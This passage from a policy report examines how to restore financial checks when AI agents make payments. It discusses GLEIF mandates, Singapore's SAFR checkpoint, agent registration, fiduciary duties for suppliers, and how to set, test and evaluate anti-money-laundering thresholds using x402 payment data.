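6. If everything matches, the firm carries out the exchange. It uses its own access details for the account, so the agent never needs the company's password.

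A shop could verify a purchase in the same way. But GLEIF's codes are for organisations, so a consumer's agent would need a credential from another source, such as a bank or card network.

The finance director could revoke the mandate herself, without waiting for an outside issuer. GLEIF considers this important because companies may create agents for short tasks and change their powers often. But a revocation protects the company only once the payment firm knows about it. If the firm refreshes its records every ten minutes and the agent makes one $50,000 exchange a minute, up to $500,000 could go through after the director revokes the mandate. Checking before every payment would nearly remove the delay but cost more. GLEIF wants designers to decide how much delay is acceptable and who bears any losses that occur during it.

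A total spending limit is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment. An agent with a mandate to spend $200 in total could show it to five shops and spend $200 at each. Each shop would find the purchase within the limit, but the principal would have spent $1,000. A card issuer can prevent this because it approves all purchases on the card. When an agent pays in stablecoins, there may be no shop or payment firm that knows the running total, so the wallet would have to enforce the limit.

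A valid mandate also doesn't prove that the agent is still running the software its principal approved. An attacker who takes over an agent could use its key, and the signatures would look correct. GLEIF leaves this problem for further work. Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to GLEIF's paper, limits the damage by keeping the keys in a separate program on secured hardware. Any AI model may propose a payment, but the program refuses anything outside the rules. The attacker could then misuse only the powers in the mandate.

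Credentials would do even less to prevent harm from many authorised payments made at once. Barr described a possible bank run in which agents notice signs of trouble at a bank and move their principals' deposits within minutes. If every agent had a valid mandate, the bank's checks would approve all the withdrawals.

GLEIF's mandate is still a proposal. Nobody has settled its exact format or a standard way for payment firms to receive it, and GLEIF acknowledges that the design cannot spread without that standard. GLEIF also runs the identity system the mandate would depend on, so it is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

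### Pilots and the Singapore proposal

Companies have begun to test similar checks. In a live pilot, the payment software companies BILL and Billtrust let agents pay invoices that a buyer has approved. Billtrust recognises the agent through Visa's protocol before BILL completes the payment (Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

Kinexys, the blockchain unit of JPMorgan's payments business, completed the first phase of a test with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euros in a Frankfurt account and could ask to exchange currency. A Kinexys agent verified the other agent's identity and compared each request with a mandate Hyundai Card had signed. The Kinexys agent could then make the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

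Both projects involve businesses that already have a relationship, so they are weak evidence about how a shop should treat a stranger's agent. The Kinexys test also used only two agents, though later phases will involve more. Daly concludes that the industry is still far from letting agents choose suppliers, negotiate and pay on their own.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published a broader design called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on July 3, 2026. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan, Circle, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its action, so a bank can stop a bad payment instead of investigating it afterwards.

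Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how the checkpoint works. Suppose an agent wants to pay $9,000 to a new supplier. The bank first matches the agent to its entry in a register. It then looks up the rules that apply, which may come from the law, the bank's own policies or the customer's mandate. A component called the disposition engine compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes:

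- Execute the payment automatically.
- Let it proceed but flag it for review.
- Hold it until a person decides.
- Deny it.

If the rules allow payments of up to $10,000 but require a person to approve new recipients, the engine holds this payment. The bank records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without detection.

It makes sense to keep this checkpoint outside the AI model. Payment systems depend on predictable rules, but an agent may answer the same prompt differently each time, according to an International Monetary Fund note cited in *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026).

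Singapore's banks don't have to adopt SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. MAS told parliament in August that its wider guidelines on AI risk would cover agents, but it was still finalising them and planned to set principles rather than technical rules.

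SAFR also seems best suited to agents that a bank has registered. If an outside agent signed in as the customer, the bank wouldn't know to send its payment through the checkpoint.

### Positions in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on payments by AI agents on September 2, 2026. Heath Tarbert of Circle testified that agents need programmable payment systems that work around the clock. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reported that members pressed Circle on which identity controls are needed when software starts a transaction. No federal law yet requires an agent to carry a credential.

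Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators, which supervise how firms use AI rather than the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this approach and calls for an updated legal framework for AI agents. The FCA can currently hold a bank responsible for an agent the bank offers, but it has less power over a company that sells a general-purpose agent and does no regulated financial business.

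The EU has more laws relevant to agents, but Gong finds that none of them is enough on its own. The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring but generally not shopping or routine payments. Its transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but don't require an agent to identify itself to a shop's checkout software. Separate laws cover crypto companies and financial firms' reliance on technology suppliers, but both mostly place duties on firms that an agent may bypass.

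Europe's work on digital identity may be more useful. GLEIF notes that the EU's rules recognise its company codes as optional data in official identity wallets. These wallets are apps where people or businesses keep verified credentials, so they could become a place to issue and revoke mandates for agents.

### Registration, and who has to check it

A credential helps only if the agent has one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to require a link between agents and the people behind them. They imagine someone who lets an AI app speed up her home internet. The app starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Months later, two FBI agents arrive because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the software agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan.

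Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates one agent from another. Thick identity allows a penalty to affect the agent that caused the harm and give it a reason to behave differently. Financial checks mostly need thin identity, because a bank or regulator is looking for someone to hold responsible. Thick identity would matter more if agents ran for months with little supervision.

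To provide both, the article proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, which its managing agent could share with other agents in limited form. An action without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's.

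Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. They would require agents that take significant economic actions to belong to a registered entity, and require anyone dealing with such an agent to verify the registration first.

Registration depends on also requiring shops, banks and exchanges to refuse unregistered agents. If the law only required operators to register, criminals would ignore it and only honest operators would bear the burden. The authorities would have to find an unregistered operator before they could punish it, which is the problem registration is supposed to solve. Shops, banks and exchanges are easier to find and have something operators want, so operators would have to register to do business with them. The SEC's rule on order limits worked in a similar way because every broker had to apply it.

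Sellers that extend credit would have their own reason to check for a certificate, because a seller that delivers $5,000 of goods on credit without seeing one might be unable to make the A-corp pay. But a seller that receives stablecoins in advance already has its money and loses little by skipping the check. A legal duty on sellers is therefore most necessary for payments that bypass banks.

Even that duty would not cover every transaction. A smart contract cannot verify a registration unless its programmers included the check, and a seller of stolen goods will not want to include it. Very small purchases would probably fall below the threshold for a "significant" action, and an operator could split a large purchase into smaller ones to stay under it.

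People can also hide behind a registered entity, as criminals already do with shell companies. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their real owners to it. An A-corp registry would have to verify owners more strictly than that. It might also need to require insurance or a minimum amount of money, because a victim gains little from suing an entity that has no money.

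*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry in which each agent's entry names one or more people or companies responsible for it. The agent would remain a legal object rather than become a new kind of corporation. Software would compare each action with the agent's legal permissions, and revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". The paper also proposes that organisations admit only registered agents. This approach would help financial checks because the responsible person or company could not shift liability to a separate entity that owns nothing.

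### A duty of loyalty or a licence for suppliers

Credentials and registration would not protect the 63-year-old woman whose agent puts her $80,000 in small AI companies. Her broker could confirm that she authorised the agent and that every trade was within its limits, but nobody would have asked her when she needs the money. The law could require the company that supplies her agent to ask.

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that companies behind conversational AI should owe users a fiduciary duty, the kind lawyers and investment advisers owe their clients. The companies would have to act in a user's best interests, protect private information and deal openly with conflicts of interest. If a company took money from payday lenders, for example, its AI would have to disclose this to anyone asking about small-business loans. If the conflict was serious enough, the AI might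 decline to answer.

Erickson argues for the duty on the grounds that people rely on these systems because they talk like trusted advisers. This argument is weaker for an agent that trades overnight without talking to its user. But the law has long imposed duties of loyalty on people because they control someone else's money, and that reason applies equally to such an agent.

Disclosure would help an agent's principal less than it would help someone reading advice. In Riedl and Desai's example, a shopper's agent paid more because the agent's supplier had a deal with the seller. The shopper might never read a notice about that deal. For agents that act alone, the duty would have to forbid such a choice unless the principal had clearly agreed to it.

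A suitability duty could apply whenever a company offers an agent that can trade in a customer's account, whether or not anyone calls the agent's choices recommendations. The company supplying the woman's agent would have to learn her age, savings and plans before the agent invested for her. If she asked for a particular share, the agent could warn her and still buy it. Erickson similarly wants an adviser that explains risks but respects the user's decision.

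A duty of loyalty lets customers sue after a loss, while a licence could add checks before one occurs. A regulator could test the agent, require the supplier to keep records and carry insurance, and stop it from operating if it broke the rules. Robo-advisers and the European firms that start payments from customers' bank accounts already work under a similar system.

| Lost check | Credential for the agent | Registration that others must verify | Duty or licence for the supplier |
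|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Yes, if the issuer verifies the principal | Yes, if the registry verifies the owner | Only if the law adds it |
| Transaction monitoring | No | No | Only if the law adds it |
| Fraud screening | Partly, by showing that the agent has permission | Partly, by making operators traceable | Partly, by comparing many users' payments |
| Suitability rule | No | No | Yes |
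| Order limits | Partly, if someone tracks the total | No | Partly, if the supplier builds them in |
| Seller vetting | Only if sellers have credentials too | Only for sellers that use registered agents | Partly, if the agent must choose shops carefully |

Even when users pay from self-hosted wallets, the supplier of a popular agent could notice that many of its agents had suddenly started paying the same new shop, and pause the payments.

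Monitoring for money laundering fits less well with a duty of loyalty. A bank reports suspicious customers to the government in secret, which customers would not expect a loyal adviser to do. Lawyers and banks combine loyalty or confidentiality with some reporting duties, so the law could require both loyalty and reporting from suppliers, but it would have to do so explicitly.

It may also be unclear which company is the supplier. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, whom GLEIF cites, counts five parties in a typical payment by an agent: the consumer, the AI company, the cloud company that runs the agent, the start-up that connects it to the payment system, and the bank. The duty makes most sense for the company that offers the agent to the customer and can stop it. A company that only makes the underlying model may know nothing about the customer or the trade.

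Suppliers might respond by removing investment features or charging more for them. People who cannot afford a human adviser would then lose help that Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations suggest is often reasonably good. Erickson replies to such worries that law firms and doctors manage to serve clients under similar duties. Their example shows that a duty is workable, but not that it is cheap, since many people go without a lawyer because of the price.

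### Agents that people run themselves

If someone downloads an open model and runs an agent on her own computer, regulators have no supplier to license. Strict duties on suppliers might encourage people to do this. Setting up an agent this way takes some skill today, so those duties would probably still cover most ordinary users, but agents are getting better at installing and configuring software for people.

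How much the loss of a check matters depends on whom it protected. People can already legally pick their own shares without advice, so someone who builds her own investment agent and loses money is in a similar position to someone who loses money on shares she picked herself. She can also protect herself by putting firm limits in the wallet, as Gong recommends, such as a spending cap and a list of approved recipients. These limits still apply if the agent misbehaves.

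A launderer's homemade agent is a greater concern, because its owner will not set limits that protect other people. Credentials and registration work better against it than duties on suppliers. GLEIF's preferred design lets the organisation using an agent issue the mandate itself, so it works just as well for software on that organisation's own computers. If banks, exchanges and shops had to refuse agents without valid credentials, the launderer would have to identify himself or find someone who didn't check. He could still pay another self-hosted wallet, where neither side has a duty to check. None of these proposals restores a check on that payment unless the tokens or the smart contract enforce it.

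Refusing agents also requires recognising them. A homemade agent that uses its owner's password and browser may look like a person. A bank could demand stronger proof that a human is present, but this would inconvenience customers who don't use agents.

### What identification reveals

Know Your Agent could expose more about a person than an ordinary identity check, because a full provenance record might contain her instructions, the pages her agent read and why it chose a product.

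A shop only has to know that someone verified the principal, that the agent may spend the money, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. It doesn't need the principal's name or original request. The operator could keep the full record and release it only in a dispute. GLEIF wants further work on the smallest record that would settle disputes without enabling surveillance.

If an agent uses the same identifier at every shop, the shops could combine their records and build a profile of its principal, even if the credential does not include a name. A new identifier for each shop would prevent this, but honest shops could then not warn each other about a dishonest agent unless the issuer could connect the identifiers when there was evidence of fraud. An issuer with that ability would hold sensitive information that a thief could steal or a government could demand.

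Like other identity checks, these can reasonably ask for less when the stakes are lower. Business payments raise fewer difficulties, although GLEIF's design would reveal which officer authorised an agent.

### Who controls the credentials

If agents cannot trade without a credential, whoever issues or recognises credentials gains power over the market. Visa already decides which agents may use its protocol. In September 2026, the payment company Ant International began working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared way to recognise trusted agents, through an industry platform that MAS convened. Gordon reports that the aim is to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise agents from each other's systems. A small developer would then not have to seek approval from each system separately. But if the three companies agreed to exclude an agent, its developer might have few alternatives.

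Who applies the rules at the moment of payment also matters. GLEIF considers five candidates to run these checks: the customer's bank, the payment network, an identity organisation, a specialised start-up, or the company using the agent. Each has commercial reasons to want the job. A bank already has legal duties but may be slow to build the technology. A large company could run the checks itself, but small businesses generally could not afford to. GLEIF suggests that different kinds of payment will need different operators.

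Competition between issuers of agent credentials would help. Websites had to buy the certificates that prove their identity to browsers until 2015, when a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free. Governments could similarly accredit several credential issuers and require banks and shops to treat them equally. This remedy has limits, because even with free certificates, a few browser makers still decide which issuers to trust. Developers would therefore need a way to appeal if a network stopped recognising their agents.

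Credentials could also make it easier for a platform to shut agents out. Amazon has to detect agents before it can block them, but it would not need to if a rule made every agent identify itself. Europe's payment law avoids this problem by requiring a bank to give access to payment firms that identify themselves, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

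## Writing the rule and judging whether it works

A credential, a freeze or a licence restores a check only if a rule sets out who must use it and when. The drafter has to choose, in order, the harm to prevent, the party that must act, the threshold, the evidence of compliance, the penalty and the treatment of firms abroad. The harm comes first because it determines who could prevent it and which payments are worth checking.

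### The harm and the party

Money laundering through AI agents' stablecoin payments and fraud by fake shops need separate rules. A rule meant to make laundering harder can exempt small payments, because large sums matter most. The same exemption would defeat a rule meant to protect principals from fake shops, because a $200 pair of headphones falls below almost any threshold in money-laundering law.

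For an x402 payment, the party able to recognise or stop the harm could be the facilitator, the token's issuer or, if there is one, the company that holds the wallet. A rule is safer if it describes the party by what it does, such as submitting other people's signed payments, than if it names a product, because products in this market can disappear within months.

The drafter must also decide whether to give small firms lighter duties. In its June proposal on stablecoin issuers, FinCEN considered an identification requirement that varied only with an issuer's size. It rejected the idea because lightly regulated issuers could become weaker points of entry to the financial system. Under the proposal, each issuer would instead fit its procedures to its own size and risks.

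### Choosing a threshold

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be made and retained by financial institutions* (2017) requires US money transmitters to record the sender's name and address, the amount, the date and the recipient's institution for each transfer of $3,000 or more. If a new customer orders the transfer in person, an employee must also examine an identity document. If the order arrives another way, the firm must record a taxpayer or passport number and how the customer paid, but doesn't have to examine a document under this rule. An agent never visits a branch, so the weaker requirement would always apply to its payments, although the firm's general procedures for verifying customers would still apply.

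Other regulators have chosen much lower thresholds. South Korea has required registered crypto firms to pass customers' details to each other for transfers of 1 million won (about $650) or more. The requirement will soon cover transfers of any size, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Rules Change Approved to Strengthen Registration and Anti-Money Laundering Requirements of VASPs* (2026).

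Businesses in the United States normally report cash transactions above $10,000. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025) lowered the threshold to $200 for check cashers, currency exchangers and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, an area with more than a million residents. In September, FinCEN (2025) replaced the order with one that set the threshold at $1,000.

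Businesses sued over the $200 order. A federal judge in Texas found that they would probably succeed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. FinCEN had not dealt with the risk that drug cartels would cross into other ZIP codes, or that the order would drive customers away. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represented one of the businesses, announced that the Ninth Circuit also ruled against FinCEN in July 2026. Bradley's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026) expects regulators to use the criticism to write a rule that is easier to defend. A drafter who wants a low threshold for agents should therefore collect evidence on evasion and lost customers before setting it.

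### The $3,000 threshold applied to agents' payments

The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base over 280 days give two averages:

- Per payment: $44,121,384 ÷ 136,708,672 payments = $0.32
- Per paying address: $44,121,384 ÷ 491,587 addresses = $89.75

The average payment would have to be about 9,300 times as large to reach $3,000, and the average address would have to spend about 33 times as much. Since the payments totaled $44.1 million, at most 14,707 of them, or one in 9,300, can have reached the $3,000 threshold. For the same reason, at most 14,707 addresses, or 3%, can have paid that much in total.

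When a few large payments carry most of the money, a threshold can exempt nearly every payment and still cover most of the value. These averages therefore don't show that a $3,000 threshold would cover hardly any money. Ling and colleagues' wider count of signed USDC authorisations on Base has this pattern, though most of the value it includes has nothing to do with x402. Those transfers averaged $5.50, but the 57,356 above $1,000, about one in 2,400, carried 89% of the money. The rest averaged 62 cents.

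The average per address is also misleading because a few operators raise it. About 93% of the paying addresses belonged to no known cluster, and together they paid others at most $12.8 million, or about $28 each.

| Design | What it would cover in the Base data | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 or more in one payment | At most 14,707 payments | A single large transfer | The same sum in smaller payments |
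| $3,000 or more in total from one address | At most 14,707 addresses | Many small payments from one address | The same sum spread over many addresses |
| A duty on the 30 listed facilitators | All 136.7 million payments | Linked addresses that use the same facilitator | Payments that anyone else submits |

A per-payment threshold is the cheapest design to implement but the easiest to avoid, because an agent can send $9,000 as four payments of $2,250 within seconds.

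A threshold on each payer's total deals with that, and US law has a precedent. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Purchases of bank checks and drafts, cashier's checks, money orders*, purchases totaling $3,000 or more count as one if they are made at the same time, or if they are made on the same day and an employee knows about them. On a public blockchain, software could add up an address's payments over any period.

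But one person can hold many addresses. Someone who wanted to move $1 million without any address reaching $3,000 would need 334 of them, slightly fewer than the operator lnpay had. Nothing suggests that lnpay was laundering money, but its wallets paid its main address an average of $1,234 each, well under the threshold. The wallets also sent about $1.26 million to each other. If the rule counted those transfers too, the average would be nearly $5,000, so the drafter has to specify which transfers count toward the total.

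A duty on facilitators would reach every payment in the count. Four facilitators submitted 95% of the payments, but the duty should probably depend on the value of payments rather than their number. Heurist, one of those four, submitted nearly 8 million payments worth $30,076, an average of less than half a cent. Meridian submitted only 114,180, but they averaged $26. Five facilitators each submitted more than $1 million and together accounted for 96% of the value. A duty that started at $1 million would exempt 25 small facilitators, including one that submitted 30 payments worth $11.75, but FinCEN's objection about weaker points of entry would apply to them.

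Payers could also avoid the listed facilitators altogether. Ling and colleagues found that 5,587 addresses had submitted signed authorisations on Base. Only 129 belonged to the listed facilitators, though many of the others served unrelated businesses.

Identifying every payer would be expensive for such small sums. At a hypothetical $2 per check, checking all 491,587 addresses would cost about $983,000. Checking only those that reached $3,000 would cost at most $29,414.

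A combination of the second and third designs looks best against money laundering. The larger facilitators would add up payments from addresses they can link, for example through a shared source of funds, and require identification when the total reaches $3,000. This would still miss people who switch facilitators. It would also sometimes group unrelated customers of one wallet company, so the company should be able to show that they are separate people.

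### Why most alerts could be false

A facilitator could also look for suspicious patterns below the threshold, but this is difficult because the crimes are rare. Suppose that a million addresses pay through the covered facilitators and 100 of them launder money. The software flags 90% of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

- True alerts: 100 × 90% = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999
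- Share of alerts that are true: 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9%

Investigators would have to clear about 111 honest payers for every launderer they found. Software that caught all 100 launderers would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 1%. Cutting the share of honest payers wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise the share of correct alerts to about 8%.

A threshold can also help. Suppose that 30,000 of the addresses reach $3,000, including 80 of the launderers. The same software would then produce 72 true alerts and about 299 false ones, so almost one alert in five would be true, but 28 launderers would escape instead of 10.

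Reports help only if someone can act on them. In *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*, another challenge to the $200 order, the court considered whether FinCEN had the capacity to act on the reports it required.

### Evidence, penalties and firms abroad

A firm can use written procedures, records or test results to show that it complies. Written procedures are the weakest evidence, as Knight Capital's certificate showed. Records are better if an examiner can search them. US money transmitters must be able to retrieve records of transfers of $3,000 or more by the sender's name, so an examiner can pick a name and ask for that person's transfers. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* explains that the IRS examines most financial firms that have no federal bank supervisor. If facilitators counted as money transmitters, the IRS would probably examine them too and would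 need staff who understand blockchains.

Test results are the best evidence because they show what the firm does. An examiner could fund ten linked addresses, send $3,500 through one facilitator and see whether it asks for identification.

The penalty has to make compliance cheaper than ignoring the rule. If a firm saves $200,000 a year by skipping checks and has a one in ten chance of being caught each year, a fine below $2 million will not deter it. When South Korea's rule on passing on customers' details took effect, the Financial Services Commission's *Enforcement of Travel Rule on VASPs to Take Effect from March 25* (2022) listed warnings, corrective orders and staff discipline as penalties. Firms that failed to keep records faced fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000 at 2026 exchange rates), a very small sum for a large exchange.

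If a firm faces a heavy fine for every launderer it misses, it may refuse anyone who looks slightly unusual. It is better to fine firms heavily for failing to run the check, and lightly or not at all for an honest mistake in running it.

US rules for money transmitters also cover foreign companies that do a substantial part of their business in the United States, but a regulator may struggle to punish a facilitator with no office or money in the country. The regulator can more easily control how domestic firms deal with foreign ones. The GENIUS Act, for example, bars exchanges from selling Americans a foreign company's payment stablecoin unless the issuer meets certain requirements.

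South Korea will let its registered firms send tokens to foreign firms and wallet providers under certain conditions, such as when the foreign firm is low-risk or the sender and recipient are the same person. Kyoung (2026) reported in *South Korea eases mandatory reporting rule for digital asset transfers* that the regulator had dropped a plan to require suspicious transaction reports on every transfer of 10 million won (about $6,540) or more. In August, however, the Financial Services Commission still said that firms should report transfers of that size when they go to foreign firms and wallet providers. Neither country's approach covers an agent that pays from a self-hosted wallet through a foreign facilitator, unless the seller or the token's issuer also has a duty.

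### How rules go wrong

When a rule displaces activity, the activity it covers falls and related activity outside the rule rises by a similar amount. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied treaties that required tax havens to share information about bank accounts. Tax evaders mostly moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country instead of bringing it home, so the least cooperative havens gained deposits. For x402, the equivalent sign would be a fall in payments through listed facilitators and a rise in payments that others submit.

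When a rule makes firms too cautious, they close accounts and reject applicants who later pass the same check elsewhere. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risks. About the same proportion had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk. Some of those customers may have been criminals, so the survey doesn't show how many honest people lost an account. A regulator could find out by requiring firms to record their reasons and reviewing a random sample of refusals.

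Splitting payments to avoid a threshold leaves a cluster just below it. Americans who split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 report commit a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations in which the IRS had seized money. The money was legal in about nine in ten of the cases where the inspector general could determine its source. Some people had innocent reasons for small deposits, such as a shop's insurance that covered no more than $10,000 in cash. A cluster below the threshold therefore shows that people are responding to the rule, but not that they are criminals. Agents would make the pattern harder to interpret, because many of them make small payments anyway.

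A firm can also comply on paper while its checks fail in practice. For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to them. International standards called for these firms to identify their customers, but in 48% of replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. Only a test of this kind could have revealed the gap, because a country's laws and a firm's procedures might both have looked sound.

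### What to measure before and after

A regulator should begin collecting these figures at least several months before the rule starts:

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Stolen or laundered money traced to covered payments | Whether the harm has fallen |
| The same for other facilitators, blockchains and plain transfers | Displacement |
| Payers refused, and the share who pass an independent review | Refusal of honest customers |
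| Payments and totals just below $3,000, compared with those just above | Splitting |
| Share of test payments that firms handle correctly | Compliance on paper |
| Staff hours, and the share of reports that investigators use | Whether the cost is worthwhile |

The number of payments alone would be a poor measure of a rule's success. On November 28, 2025, x402 payments on Base fell by about 1.8 million a day when three wallets that had been paying themselves stopped. If a new rule had taken effect that day, the drop would have made it look effective.

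A regulator could copy the method that Ling and colleagues used. They compared the 21 days before and after each important date, allowing for the existing trend. They then repeated the test on 159 dates when nothing notable had happened, to see how large a change could arise by chance. The method helps to identify an unusual change but doesn't show its cause. For example, it could not separate the effects of the main facilitator's new fee and the operators' shutdowns in January, when payments fell by about 684,000 a day.

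A comparison group can help separate the rule's effect from other causes. Suppose traced laundering falls from $10 million to $6 million in a group under the rule and from $10 million to $8 million in a similar group outside it. The rule's estimated effect is then a $2 million reduction, because the other $2 million of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

Solana would be a poor comparison for a rule on Base because payers could easily switch between the two blockchains. Of the 10,681 offers in Coinbase's catalogue that accepted payment on Solana, all but 30 also accepted it on Base. If payers switched, the regulator would count the same movement twice, as a fall on one blockchain and a rise on the other.

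A random comparison group would be better. The regulator could list the addresses that had already reached $3,000, group those that appear to share an owner, and have facilitators identify the owners of a randomly chosen half of the groups six months before the rest. It would analyze every group as first assigned, even if the owner stopped using those addresses. Some owners would move to new addresses that nobody could link to them, so the regulator would also need to watch total activity on other routes.

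The regulator should publish its evaluation method in advance, because choices about data can change the result. Since 2016, FinCEN has required title insurers in certain areas to identify the people behind companies that buy expensive homes without a mortgage. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala estimated in 2018 that these purchases fell by about 70%. In 2022, Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi found that the same requirement had little or no effect.

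### When to repeal the rule

The drafter should decide in advance what result would end the rule, since a regulator that has spent years enforcing it may find reasons to keep it. A reasonable test is whether, after two years, the harm on covered and uncovered routes combined has fallen relative to the comparison group. The rule should end if the harm hasn't fallen even though firms are passing their test payments, or if it has fallen only slightly and the burden on firms and honest customers clearly outweighs the benefit.

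If firms fail the test payments, nobody has tried the rule properly yet, so the regulator should enforce it before judging whether it works. If people split payments to stay under the threshold, the threshold could apply to the total of linked payments. If activity has moved to another firm, the law could extend the duty to that firm. Extending it would achieve little if the activity has moved to transfers that no firm can stop.

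A rule is also easy to misjudge when the crime it targets is rare. If the number of detected launderers fell from 100 to 80, the drop could be chance, or launderers could have become better at hiding. The regulator might need several years of data, or data from a larger area, to tell whether the rule had worked. Until then, an expiry date would make the regulator justify each renewal. The $200 border order expired after about six months, which forced FinCEN to decide whether to continue it, and FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000.
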